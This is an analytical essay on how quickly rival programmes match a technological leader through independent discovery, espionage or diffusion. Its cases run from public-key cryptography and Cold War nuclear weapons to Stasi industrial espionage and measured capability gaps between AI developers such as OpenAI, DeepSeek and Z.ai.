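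Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 with a background in number theory. When a colleague told him about Ellis's problem that autumn, he solved it in an evening. His method relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. One picks a secret number a and sends g^a, the other picks b and sends g^b, and both can calculate g^(ab). The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, so an eavesdropper who sees both messages has no practical way to work out the key.

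American academics worked on the same problem without access to any of this. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, devised a scheme in which an eavesdropper must do roughly the square of the users' work, so if the users take a million steps, the eavesdropper must take about a trillion. At Stanford, Whitfield Diffie thought of public-key encryption in 1975, and he and Martin Hellman published a method of key exchange in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT then found the cipher now known as RSA, which is essentially the same as Cocks's.

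| Step | GCHQ | American academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie, spring 1975 | About 5 years |
| A cipher based on prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, spring 1976 | About 2 years |

GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997. The last gap is the least certain, because Williamson did not write up his method until August 1976 and the earlier date comes from GCHQ's own account. This is still one of the clearest historical cases of independent discovery, because nobody has produced good evidence of a leak to the Americans, and they made the two practical discoveries in the opposite order.

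The gaps are long for work that needed little more than pencil and paper. Few people outside the secret agencies studied cryptography in the early 1970s, so few could have made the discovery. Progress was faster after Diffie and Hellman, at Stanford, had published. Their paper explained what a public-key cipher would have to do but did not provide one. Building on that paper, and independently of GCHQ, the MIT group had RSA about five months later.

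GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography several years before academics did, but the lead gave it no lasting advantage. It made hardly any practical use of the idea, while the academics' version became the basis of secure commerce on the internet.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of a fission bomb to start nuclear fusion. American physicists struggled for years to find a design in which the fusion fuel would burn before the explosion blew it apart. In January 1951 Stanislaw Ulam proposed using the fission bomb to compress fuel in a separate second stage. Edward Teller saw that radiation from the fission bomb could compress the fuel, and the two described the idea in a joint report that March. The United States tested the design on 1 November 1952 in a shot called Mike, which released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT.

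The Soviet programme started with a different design. In 1948 Andrei Sakharov proposed a bomb he called the layer cake, which surrounded a fission bomb with alternating shells of uranium and fusion fuel. It exploded with the force of 400,000 tons of TNT in August 1953 but could not easily be made much more powerful. In the spring of 1954 Sakharov, Yakov Zeldovich and their colleagues had the idea of using radiation to compress a separate stage. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that several of them had apparently thought of it at the same time. They tested a bomb of this type on 22 November 1955.

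The Soviet Union was three years behind the United States in both finding the idea and testing it. Each side took about 20 months to get from the idea to an explosion.

Historians still argue about how independent the Soviet idea was. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for Moscow at Los Alamos, could not have betrayed the Teller–Ulam design, because British police arrested him a year before it existed. But in 1948 he had given Soviet intelligence a description of an earlier scheme, devised with John von Neumann, that already used radiation to compress fusion fuel. Soviet physicists apparently failed to see its importance for years.

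A second theory is that Soviet scientists learned from fallout. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in 1990 that debris from Mike would have shown a skilled chemist that the fuel had been highly compressed. Yuli Khariton, the Soviet weapons laboratory's former scientific director, and two colleagues replied that their country could not yet collect and analyse such debris. Sakharov's memoirs support them. He and a colleague gathered fresh snow to test for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

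Information may also have reached the Soviet physicists in other ways. The American physicist John Wheeler lost a secret document about the design on a train in January 1953, and it was never found. The Soviet breakthrough also came within weeks of a huge American test on 1 March 1954, whose fallout made news around the world. This does not prove that the Soviet physicists had help with the decisive step, but the two programmes certainly did not start from separate bodies of knowledge. If they did have help, the case is even weaker evidence that rivals quickly find the same thing unaided, because even with it the Soviet Union was three years behind.

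### Knowing that it can be done

Soviet physicists at least learned from the Mike test that a bomb of that power was possible. How much such knowledge helps depends on what else comes with it. Suppose a programme has eight candidate approaches, only one of which works, and needs two months to try each. If it tries them in random order, it will take nine months on average to find the right one. If it learns which approach succeeded elsewhere, it needs two. If it learns only that one of the eight works, it still needs nine on average, but it has a reason to continue after the first few failures. Without that knowledge, a programme that stopped after three attempts at most would miss the right approach five times out of eight.

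The hydrogen bomb looks more like the case in which a rival learns only that something works. About 17 months passed between Mike and the Soviet idea, and for much of that time Soviet physicists were still working on the layer cake and on another design that proved hopeless. Mike may have helped keep the work funded, but it did not direct the physicists to the right design. The value of knowing that a bomb works is even harder to isolate in the case of the Soviet fission bomb, because the Soviets also had stolen designs.

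Rivals can learn more from an AI system on public sale, such as a reasoning model, than from a distant explosion, because they can test the system as often as they like. They would learn much less from a project that used its AGI only internally, and might not even know that it had succeeded.

### Fewer possible discoverers

The cost of AGI could slow independent discovery. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody understands well. Historians usually don't know how many people tried to make a discovery and failed. Merton argued that if funders support only one or two groups to avoid duplication, a discovery may become far from inevitable, at least for a time.

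Only a few states could attempt a hydrogen bomb. After the United States and the Soviet Union, Britain succeeded in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. In the earlier model of equal projects, the average gap was four times as long with two projects as with five, so the number of organisations that can afford to attempt AGI strongly affects the gap.

If a step towards AGI can be shown to work in a small experiment, any competent university group might find it. If it works only in a model that costs billions to train, perhaps half a dozen organisations can discover that it works, however many people have had the idea. These organisations are less isolated from one another than Los Alamos and its Soviet counterpart were. They share research and recruits and can examine each other's products, so their discoveries should come closer together than the two to five years that separated the secret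 programmes.

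## The historical record of stolen technology

The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The bomb was a copy of an American one, and its builders worked from stolen documents, although historians disagree about how much time the documents saved. It is a better guide to what a rival gains from espionage than the Soviet hydrogen bomb, because historians still dispute whether spies helped with the latter.

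### What the spies passed on

A fission bomb needs a critical mass, which is enough uranium-235 or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. The simplest design, used at Hiroshima, fires one piece of uranium-235 into another to form a critical mass. The Nagasaki bomb used implosion, in which surrounding explosives compress a plutonium core. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the plutonium's density cuts the amount needed to a quarter.

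The most important spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, were Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Hall, a physicist, was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. The two men separately gave Moscow the implosion design, which reassured Soviet scientists that the FBI had not planted it. This was especially important because the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to fear execution if the first test failed.

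Spies also supplied a good deal besides the design.

| Material | Source |
|---|---|
| Methods of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium | Hall and Fuchs |
| Plans of the Oak Ridge plant | Russell McNutt |
| Data on a Canadian reactor, and 162 micrograms of uranium-235 | Alan Nunn May |
| A sample of part of the plutonium bomb's trigger | David Greenglass |

Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, covering machinery and factories as well as basic principles. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees took part, and most did so because they sympathized with communism. Many leading scientists shared that sympathy, so stricter vetting would have excluded talented people. The FBI and army intelligence split the job of catching spies but were hostile to each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also worried a great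 deal that Congress would find out how much it cost.

The implosion design was especially valuable because the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium ore, and the Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply. Soviet engineers could breed plutonium for an implosion bomb from the poorer ore they had, but separating enough uranium-235 for a Hiroshima-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen design therefore made the Allies' control of ore less effective.

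Export controls on advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Stolen training methods weaken them in the same way, by reducing the number of chips the thief needs. But no known method lets a programme train a frontier model on a handful of chips, so the controls still have some effect.

### What the Americans published

The United States itself released some of what Soviet engineers needed. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb project. Officials thought the public had a right to know about the bomb, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of what the report contained anyway. An approved text would also show tens of thousands of former employees what they could discuss.

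In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, the historian Michael Gordin describes how Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report as a guide to isotope separation methods, a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for thousands of workers new to the field. Groves cared most about protecting advanced technical details. His critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time, and Gordin considers them closer to the truth. In the earlier example of a programme with eight candidate approaches, learning which one works saves seven months out of nine.

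The Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 public account of the atomic bomb project, deliberately left out some details, and Soviet spies supplied some of them. Publication can make theft more productive in AI too, because researchers who have studied the leading firm's papers know what to ask their spies for.

### How many years it saved

The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. By that estimate, espionage saved two or three years of what would have been a six- or seven-year lag behind the United States. Holloway stresses that the Soviet Union already had strong physicists and radiochemists, whose own research was well advanced by 1941. Their expertise allowed them to use the stolen material, and would also have allowed them to build a bomb fairly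 soon without it.

Gordin questions whether the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists repeatedly checked the stolen data and adapted it to their own needs, which may have taken about as long as producing it themselves. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues in response that checking a design should be easier than inventing one. That is plausible, but how much easier is unclear. The essay also acknowledges that Holloway's dates appear to be a subjective guess. Two to three years is a reasonable estimate of the time saved, but the true figure could be much lower.

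The theft itself accounted for almost none of the Soviet delay in building an atomic bomb. Information from Fuchs and Hall was reaching Moscow by the spring of 1945, before the first American test, but the Soviet Union took about four more years to test its own bomb because it had to check the documents, obtain uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. In the earlier calculation, an AI programme needed three months to put a stolen method to use.

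A thief with enough chips could use stolen model weights much sooner than a stolen bomb design. The bomb would still have to be built, and only an explosion would test it conclusively, whereas the thief could get a fair idea of a copied model's quality by asking it questions for a day. Silkworm eggs may be a closer parallel. *Stealing trade secrets* (American Economic Association, 2020) recounts that two monks smuggled some out of China in the sixth century, and that silk factories soon appeared across the eastern Mediterranean. The monks needed only a few eggs because silkworms breed, much as a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights because files can be duplicated.

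A stolen training method is more like the bomb design. Engineers can try it on small models first, but they may need a very expensive training run to find out whether it works at full scale.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that theft of ideas will matter less if existing techniques will produce transformative AI once neural networks are large enough, as the scaling hypothesis holds. Spies would then find no equivalent of the implosion design, though they could still steal engineering details. The essay's latest sources are from 2021, before reasoning models. Rivals could reproduce those models once they knew the basic idea, which suggests that compact ideas still matter.

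### What certainty was worth

Gordin accepts that the spies greatly reduced the Soviet Union's uncertainty, even if they saved it no time. Suppose a bomb takes exactly four years with a proven design, and two, four or six years with equal probability without one. The average wait is the same, but the proven design cuts the chance of still having no bomb after five years from one in three to zero. A government that knows roughly when it will have a weapon can plan a confrontation for after that date, which might be reckless without that knowledge.

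Soviet nuclear espionage may have helped cause the Korean War. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention, but he agreed in 1950. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a history of Soviet espionage by Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev for the claim that he changed his mind partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to deter the Americans. If so, the war might have started later without the spies, or not at all.

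That conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. Gordin reports that Stalin did not think nuclear weapons were very important strategically, although he understood how much they meant to the Americans. Other circumstances had changed by 1950. The Communists had won the Chinese civil war, and American combat troops had left South Korea. If Stalin did expect the bomb to keep the United States out, he was wrong, because American forces intervened within days.

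Espionage may have had political effects even before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1946, while governments were discussing international control of nuclear weapons, it emerged that Alan Nunn May had spied for Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the discovery made such control less likely. Nobody can say by how much, because the United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspections and the United Nations veto. Still, a government that catches a partner stealing is likely to trust it less. In race models, such distrust counts as enmity, and a theft between AI projects could increase it even if the thief gained little time.

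### East Germany's stolen industrial secrets

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated the benefits of espionage for an entire economy. They used a database from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which survived by luck after the Berlin Wall fell. It lists scientific and technical information from informants in the West, with the date, source and keywords for each item. The economists matched 151,627 items to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items concerned computers and electronics.

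East German firms could ask the Stasi for what they needed. In November 1986, for example, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered some of the material in 1988.

Glitz and Meyersson measured technological progress by total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They calculated its growth as the growth in output per worker minus about a third of the growth in capital per worker. If output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 3%, productivity grows by about 2%.

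In simplified form, the equation that Glitz and Meyersson (2017) estimated in a draft of the paper is:

change in gap = ρ × S + η × P − θ × G + industry effect + year effect + error

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, and the equation models its change over three years. S is the number of stolen items from the previous three years per million euros of East German output. P is the difference between the two countries' patent applications per million euros, which stands in for their open research. G is the gap at the start. The industry effects account for lasting differences between industries, and the year effects account for events that affected all industries at once. A negative ρ means stolen information helped East Germany catch up.

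The draft's main estimate of ρ is −0.049. An increase in information of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros, therefore reduced the gap by about 7 percentage points over the next three years. Glitz and Meyersson's published estimate is slightly larger, at 7.3 points.

This relationship could understate or overstate the benefit of espionage. When West German firms were innovating quickly, informants had more to steal just as East Germany was falling further behind, which would hide some of the benefit. But if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, the benefit would look too large.

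To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson looked for changes in the flow of information that did not reflect the Stasi's current priorities. They first used only the flow they would expect from informants who were already active in 1970, given the industries those informants covered then. They next used the loss of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger estimates than −0.049, though the differences were not statistically significant. Glitz and Meyersson also checked 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information. Stolen information had no clear relationship with productivity there, as one would expect if the East German result was real.

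Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Figures in an earlier draft of their paper imply that East German productivity was about 35% of the West German level, so a loss of that size would have reduced it to about 30%. But that draft implied a loss of only about 6%. The estimate of the total effect is therefore much less certain than that of the three-year effect, which hardly changed between the two versions.

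A few excellent reports produced most of the gains. Evaluators gave the top mark to only about 3% of the reports they graded, but these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Average reports had no detectable effect. Oddly, low-value reports seemed to help a little, so the grades may not have been very reliable.

Stolen information also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany. The draft gives these estimates of ρ:

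| Industries by initial productivity gap | Estimated effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Largest quarter | −0.032 (not statistically significant) |

In the worked examples of theft, by contrast, a close rival saved almost no time. Those examples assumed that every programme could use what it stole equally well, but judging by the German figures, closer rivals seem to use it better. Theft may help a programme most when it is far enough behind to have something to learn and skilled enough to apply it. China's leading AI developers seem to fit that description better than East Germany's computer industry did.

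### When theft replaces research

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that espionage displaced the country's own research. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm that copies a design may have nothing new to patent. But the historian Kristie Macrakis had reached a similar conclusion from the Stasi's files. In remarks reported by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader.

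East German electronics fell further behind West Germany's even though electronics was the Stasi's main target. The draft's figures imply that West German productivity in the industry was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, and that the ratio would have reached about 6.6 without espionage. Macrakis points out that East Germany had successfully reverse-engineered the IBM 360, a leading mainframe computer of the 1960s, but that espionage was not enough when it tried to make advanced memory chips.

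Slower research can cancel out everything a programme gains from theft. Under Gan's formula for a follower's long-run lag, a programme that does research at half the firm's speed and closes 10% of the gap each month through diffusion ends up 0.5/0.10, or five months, behind. If spying raises the 10% to 12% but the programme's managers then let its own research slow to 40% of the firm's speed, the lag is 0.6/0.12, which is still five months.

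AI projects could benefit from stolen information sooner than East German factories did. The factories had to turn each report into a product, often without Western machines because of a trade embargo. An AI programme with enough chips could use a stolen method in the next model it trains. It may also have stronger reasons to continue its own research, since it aims to overtake the leader and its spies could lose their access.

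### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* that modern weapons are so complex that stealing their designs helps much less than it once did. They compare two attempts to catch up. Britain's Dreadnought made every existing battleship obsolete in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early intelligence about the ship. In the late 1990s, China began work on a stealth fighter to rival the American F-22. It relied heavily on cyber espionage, but some twenty years later its aircraft was still inferior.

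Part of the explanation is the number of components that can interfere with one another. According to Gilli and Gilli, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Five hundred components form about 125,000 pairs, while 300,000 form about 45 billion. A copier therefore needs what economists call absorptive capacity, which includes laboratories, specialised machines and workers with long experience of similar projects.

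The Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the United States made unusually quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to produce them. The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls. An AI programme that has stolen a training method but lacks chips is in a similar position, and it may also try to buy them illegally.

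The battleship and the fighter differ in much more than complexity, so the comparison between them is only suggestive. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that export controls and intellectual property law also make it harder for China to catch up, and that Gilli and Gilli do not discuss at length how the arms trade affects the spread of military technology. In an interview with Gady, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019), Mauro Gilli says only that imitation has become much harder, not that it is impossible.

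The argument is much weaker for model weights than for aircraft, because a copied file is identical to the original, while anyone copying an aircraft has to reproduce its components to within a fraction of a millimetre.

The system that trains a model is more like the fighter, because thousands of chips and a lot of software have to work together for months. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli warns that stolen designs may be out of date, lack technical details or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. Stolen training code could have the same problems, but AI engineers can often find a fault by running the code again, which is much quicker than building another aircraft.

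### What people know but have not written down

Documents are also incomplete because much of what engineers know is tacit. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections. They argue that if all the designers stopped work without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and later scientists would have to reinvent much of the technology instead of simply copying it.

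The United States struggled to reproduce its own technology when it tried to make more Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads. It had few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all of the staff who knew how to do it had left or retired. The effort took ten years and cost more than $90 million, as Gilli and Gilli recount. A foreign thief would have been in a worse position, because the Americans had the original material and could still ask some former staff.

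The need for tacit knowledge may also explain why Soviet physicists spent so long checking the 10,000 pages. They still built the bomb, because they had enough experience of their own to work out what the documents omitted. The need for tacit knowledge holds back a rival with little expertise much more than one already near the frontier.

Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, wrote with colleagues that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line that Gilli and Gilli quote. AI developers write down more than most engineers. Their work is largely code, and they record their experiments and discuss problems in written messages. Someone who stole all of this could reconstruct many decisions that a shipbuilder would have explained only in person.

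Research taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches are promising, is harder to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who observed that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley have much better taste than beginners, and that professors have better taste still. The essay leaves open whether the best researchers differ as much from their closest competitors. If they don't, taste gives the leader little protection against a strong rival.

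A rival can also acquire tacit knowledge by recruiting the people who have it. American industrial spies in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries looked for skilled workers as well as machines. The Soviet Union brought home some of its atomic spies, including George Koval, but made limited use of them because it did not fully trust them. An AI company that openly hires a competitor's engineer has less reason to distrust that person.

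Tacit knowledge will protect a leader less if AI systems take over much of the research, because a thief who copies such a system's weights also gets its skill at choosing experiments, even if nobody can explain how it chooses.

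## Measured gaps between AI developers

Bombs and aircraft are only rough guides to AI, where a rival can sometimes reproduce a new system within months. Researchers have measured this delay by comparing when different developers reached the same level of capability.

### GPT-3 and its imitators

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, by far the largest language model anyone had announced. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how other developers obtained similar models over the next two and a half years. Seven of his nine case studies cover models he called GPT-3-like, meaning roughly that they had a similar design and purpose and were at least as capable.

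Within 7 months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher. The first equally good model with open weights, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. It was also the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately.

Cottier distinguished two ways a model or method spreads besides open publication and independent discovery (which he calls "multiple discovery"). In replication, a developer trains a new model from scratch with the same architecture and comes within 2% of the original's benchmark scores. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result.

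Before OPT-175B, developers reached GPT-3-like models mainly through incremental research, which produced nine of them. Cottier found little independent discovery and no sign that leaks or espionage had mattered. But OpenAI had published its results, so nobody needed to rediscover them. If OpenAI had kept them secret, he thinks another developer would have built a model as capable as GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it after about 6 months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

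Cottier also estimated how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than expected. The average trend in training compute implied that it arrived 25 months early. Adjusting for the fact that leading models are often well above that trend reduced the figure to 2 months. An offhand remark by a researcher who had trained large language models suggested 12 months. Cottier weighted these estimates at 30%, 50% and 20%, which gives 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The 2-month estimate, which has half the weight, is based partly on his visual reading of a chart.

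Followers faced different obstacles. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but mainly lacked the insight that a model as large as GPT-3 would be so useful. Cottier guesses that learning of GPT-3 sped up their work by six months. For most other developers, the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. He estimates that a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters.

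The 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B are a poor measure of how long replication takes, because Meta wasn't trying to replicate GPT-3 for most of that time. Its project took only 78 days, including 33 days of training, and publication followed about four months later. Meta spent about $6 million on compute, including trial and error, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. The difference was partly due to better chips.

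Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would publish less about their language models, as OpenAI soon did with GPT-4. But followers can now buy access to most of their rivals' leading models. Many of the strongest followers are now Chinese companies that release their models' weights, which was not the case when OPT-175B came out.

### How quickly rivals reproduced reasoning models

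OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training recipe. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* recounts that DeepSeek showed a smaller reasoning model in November. DeepSeek released the full R1 in January 2025, the same month that another Chinese company, Moonshot, published its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5.

Developers of open models responded to o1-preview much faster than to GPT-4. On WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, it took more than a year for an open model to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the open model R1 followed o1-preview after four months, though it did not fully catch up.

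DeepSeek's paper explains how R1 learned to reason. The model received problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics exercises, and wrote a group of answers to each one. Training then made the better answers more likely. Each answer's score was

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives right answers a score of +1.7 and wrong ones −0.6. The developer doesn't need people to write worked solutions, or a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer is.

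DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, so it can't have copied that part from o1. Moonshot's method was broadly similar. Neither company used tree search, which explores many lines of reasoning like a chess program, or a separate model to grade every step. Many outsiders had suspected that o1 relied on one or both of these techniques.

Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote in late January 2025 that DeepSeek's paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen knew OpenAI's unpublished method, so he was well placed to judge whether the ideas were the same, but he was relying on DeepSeek's paper to judge whether it had reached them alone. Still, OpenAI had little to gain from crediting DeepSeek with independent discovery.

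At about the same time, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had proof that DeepSeek had used distillation, as Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports. Both claims could be true, because a company can find a training method itself and still train on a rival's answers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead credited DeepSeek with new ideas built on other people's published work.

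DeepSeek later denied having trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, says he can't be completely sure the denial is true, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1's training recipe suggest it works well enough without such examples. This is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need them, though it does not show whether the company used any.

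R1 was still not a fully independent discovery, because OpenAI had disclosed when it announced o1 that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. In the earlier example of a programme with eight candidate approaches, this is more like learning which approach works than learning only that one of them does. Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a strong rival needs to reproduce a method from a good hint. It is weak evidence of how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had used o1 only internally.

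### How often the lead changes hands

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the scores it published in May 2026, the lead passed between OpenAI and Google four times in under four months.

| Date | Company that took the lead | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
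| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |

The later differences are too small to show which company was ahead. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.7 points, but the uncertainty range for each model is more than ten points wide. The safer conclusion is that the two companies were level for most of the winter.

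Other American companies were not far behind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 overtook GPT-5.2 Pro after eight weeks, and Meta's Muse Spark did so after four months. The previous year, xAI's Grok 4 equalled OpenAI's o3 after twelve weeks.

These intervals are closer to six weeks, the average gap in the earlier example of five projects that share most of their work, than to six months, the gap between fully separate projects. The comparison is loose because companies choose when to release a model and may rush one out to answer a competitor. Still, no American company in this period held a detectable lead on the index for more than a few months.

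### How far open and Chinese models lag

Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to the same analysis by Epoch. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap was the time since that date.

The result depends on what counts as significantly better. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark data and recalculated every score. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as caught up. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright raises the average gap from four months to six.

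Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the frontier by three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Over nearly the same period, it found that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. One reason the open models' lag was shorter than the Chinese models' is that the open group also includes American models such as Meta's Llama, which was the first open model to match GPT-4 on WeirdML.

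Even for a single model, the gap depends on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. Moonshot's gap is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release, but only five if counted from November, when Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the best model. Epoch's method uses the later date, and its generous treatment of ties can shorten the gap further.

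The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and was therefore about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models that were only two months old.

CAISI adapted its method from exam scoring. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is

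p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

The gap was small on some tests and very large on others.

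| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |

The first three tests are public, so developers can train for them, deliberately or by accident. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it secret, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also unpublished. Mathematics competitions also leave the best models almost no room to improve. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it did not choose them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

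### One model, six estimates

Several evaluators tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with American models overall and in cyber tasks, such as writing code to exploit a software flaw. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) looked for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

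| Evaluator | Tasks | Comparable closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 at most |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | All areas | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

All of these lags are measured from the release of the older model, so the differences come from the tasks and the evaluator, not the starting date. Z.ai's claim is the hardest to accept, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's secret programming test.

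AISI's short tasks test separate skills, such as finding a weakness in a website. Its longest published comparison is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on this attack than on the short tasks. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks the cyber skill for the next step or is bad at long tasks. Being bad at long tasks would matter for AGI, which would have to work for days or weeks.

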